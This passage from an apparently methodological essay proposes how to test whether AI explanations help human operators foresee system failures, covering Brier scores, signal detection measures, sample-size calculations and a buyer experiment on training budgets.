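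The failures also need to be varied. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects that the automatic checks did not reveal. People fixed the defect 75% of the time in one task but only 8% in another. If every operator saw the same four failures, the result might depend more on those failures than on the displays. Researchers should instead draw each operator's failures at random from a pool of at least a hundred.

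### What to measure

The Brier score measures how accurate a probability forecast is. For each case it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability of failure and *o* is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. Lower averages are better, and people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Hullman and colleagues recommend scoring rules with this property.

When failures are rare, even good foresight barely changes the Brier score. An operator who says 2% every time averages 0.0196. Now suppose another operator picks out ten risky cases that include three of the four failures, gives each a 30% chance of failure and gives every other case 0.5%. That is impressive foresight, but the average falls only to about 0.0155. Researchers should therefore report how much of the constant forecast's score an operator removes, which in this example is

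1 − 0.0155 / 0.0196 ≈ 0.21

To measure false security, researchers would ask operators after each stage how many out of ten similar failures they would catch. An operator who expects to catch eight out of ten but catches half is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Each operator would see only a few failures, so researchers should compare group averages rather than judge individuals.

In their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people could become better at catching errors without becoming better judges of their own work, so a study needs to measure that judgment directly. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. After seeing their first-round results, people fixed more defects in the second round, but their average confidence barely changed.

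Researchers should count false alarms as well as errors caught. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that people who oversee a system can introduce errors of their own. An operator can also catch more failures just by intervening more often. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones from a general readiness to object. A standard measure of this ability is

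*d′* = *z*(share of failures caught) − *z*(share of false alarms)

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. An operator who catches 50% of failures with 5% false alarms has a *d′* of about 1.64. Catching 60% with 8.2% false alarms gives the same *d′*. An explanation that produced this change would have made the operator more suspicious but no better at telling good outputs from bad.

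### What each position predicts

The trial could refute each of the main positions, because they make different predictions.

| Position | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations help operators foresee failures | Forecasts improve more with real explanations than with empty ones, and stay better after withdrawal | Real explanations improve forecasts no more than empty ones |
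| Explanations give false security | They raise the number of failures operators expect to catch by more than the number they do catch | The gap between expected and actual catches stays the same or narrows |
| Explanations displace practised skill | After withdrawal, trained operators who had explanations forecast worse than those who never had them | They forecast at least as well |
| Explanations help only when operators can check them | Operators catch more failures only where the explanation makes a check possible | They catch just as many more where no check is possible |
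| Familiarity matters more than explanations | Trained operators without explanations forecast better than newcomers with real ones | The newcomers forecast at least as well |

A study that tests whether checking matters would need independent judges to decide, before anyone sees the results, which failures an explanation makes checkable. Otherwise researchers could label a failure "checkable" just because people had caught it.

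Several of these positions could be right at once. Real explanations might improve operators' forecasts slightly but raise their confidence much more, which would increase false security even as forecasts improved. Or explanations might help newcomers but hold back trained operators, in which case an armed force could use explanations in early training and remove them later.

Supporters most need to see real explanations help operators predict failures better than empty ones do. For critics, the most important result is how well operators predict failures after the explanations are withdrawn, because it would show whether explanations had weakened the skill Wood wants handlers to have.

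### How many people it would take

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real. To detect a change from a share *p*₁ to a share *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent judgments. Suppose explanations raise accuracy in the final quiz from 61% to 66%. The formula gives about 1,450 judgments per group, or 36 people answering 40 questions each.

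But answers from the same person tend to resemble one another, so each extra answer adds less information. If they correlate at 0.05, researchers need to multiply the sample by

1 + (40 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.95

which raises the number to about 107 people per group. To detect a rise as small as the two points in Hong and Roth's study with 28 volunteers, they would need about 680 per group.

It is harder to study how often operators catch errors, because an operator who reviews 200 cases sees only four failures. Distinguishing a 50% catch rate from a 60% one takes about 385 failures per group. That requires about 96 operators per group, or 111 if each operator's answers correlate with one another at 0.05.

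Researchers would need still more people to test whether training changes the effect of explanations. Suppose real explanations raise newcomers' catch rate from 50% to 60% but leave trained operators' rate at 50%. Detecting that difference in effects would take about twice as many people in each group as detecting the newcomers' improvement alone.

| What researchers want to detect | Judgments per group | People per group if answers are independent | People per group if answers correlate at 0.05 |
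|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz accuracy rising from 61% to 66% | 1,450 | 36 | 107 |
| Errors caught rising from 50% to 60% | 385 | 96 | 111 |
| The same rise in errors caught among newcomers but not trained operators | 777 | 194 | 223 |

The full trial would therefore need about 1,340 people in its six groups. Paying each of them $30 an hour for eight hours of practice and testing would cost about $320,000. The stages with two failures per operator could detect differences of about 10 points between two full groups, but comparisons involving only half a group would be less precise.

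A trial of this size would also be informative if it found no benefit. If operators given real explanations and those given empty ones caught the same share of errors in the main test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +5 percentage points. That would rule out a large benefit, which most earlier studies were too small to do.

These figures are still optimistic, because some failures are much easier to catch than others and many operators would see the same ones. Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating an experiment before running it. Researchers could simulate operators of varying ability and failures of varying difficulty, build in an effect, and see how often the planned analysis finds it.

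A cheaper first trial could include only newcomers, with 111 people per display and 333 in all. It could show whether newcomers catch more errors with real explanations than with empty ones, but not whether real explanations displace a trained operator's skill.

### Whether buyers would cut training

Wood fears that organisations will treat explanations as a substitute for training. This fear is about commanders and buyers, so researchers would have to test it on them in a separate experiment.

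Military officers and hospital managers who buy AI systems could each read a file about one system. All the files would give the same error rate, test results and price. One version would add that the system explains its outputs, another would describe an equally impressive but unrelated feature, such as a sharper display, and a third would mention no extra feature. Participants would then divide a fixed budget between buying more units, testing them and training operators. They would also estimate how many hours of training an operator needs before using the system alone, and how many of its errors a trained operator would catch.

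If readers of the explainability version assign fewer hours of training than both other groups, that would support Wood. If readers of the sharper-display version cut training just as much, the problem would be that buyers are too easily impressed by features in general.

If the hours participants choose have a standard deviation of 20, detecting a cut of six hours would take about 175 people for each version, or 525 in all. Senior officers are hard to recruit, so each could instead judge one file with explanations and one without. If a person's two answers correlated at 0.5, about 87 people would be enough for that comparison. But people who saw both files could more easily guess what the researchers were looking for.

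The experiment could also test a remedy. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with tests of whether overseers catch errors. A checklist might cover only whether the overseer has adequate training and a stop button. Such lists are cheap, but an organisation can satisfy them without showing that its oversight works. Performance tests give better evidence but cost more, and organisations may have to repeat them after updates or staff changes.

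Researchers could give half the participants a completed checklist and the other half the results of a test in which operators with little training missed most of the system's errors. If participants who saw the checklist cut training but those who saw the test results did not, regulators would have a good reason to require such tests.

Hypothetical choices may differ from real purchases, where budgets are tight and several people have to agree. Researchers could compare the results with contracts to see whether organisations provided less training after buying systems with explanations than after buying similar systems without them. Contracts alone could not prove that explanations caused any cut in training, because systems with explanations may also be newer or easier to use.

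Buyers would be right to spend less on training if newcomers with real explanations did as well as trained operators in the main trial. Wood's fear would be justified if buyers cut training and the trial showed that explanations could not make up for it.
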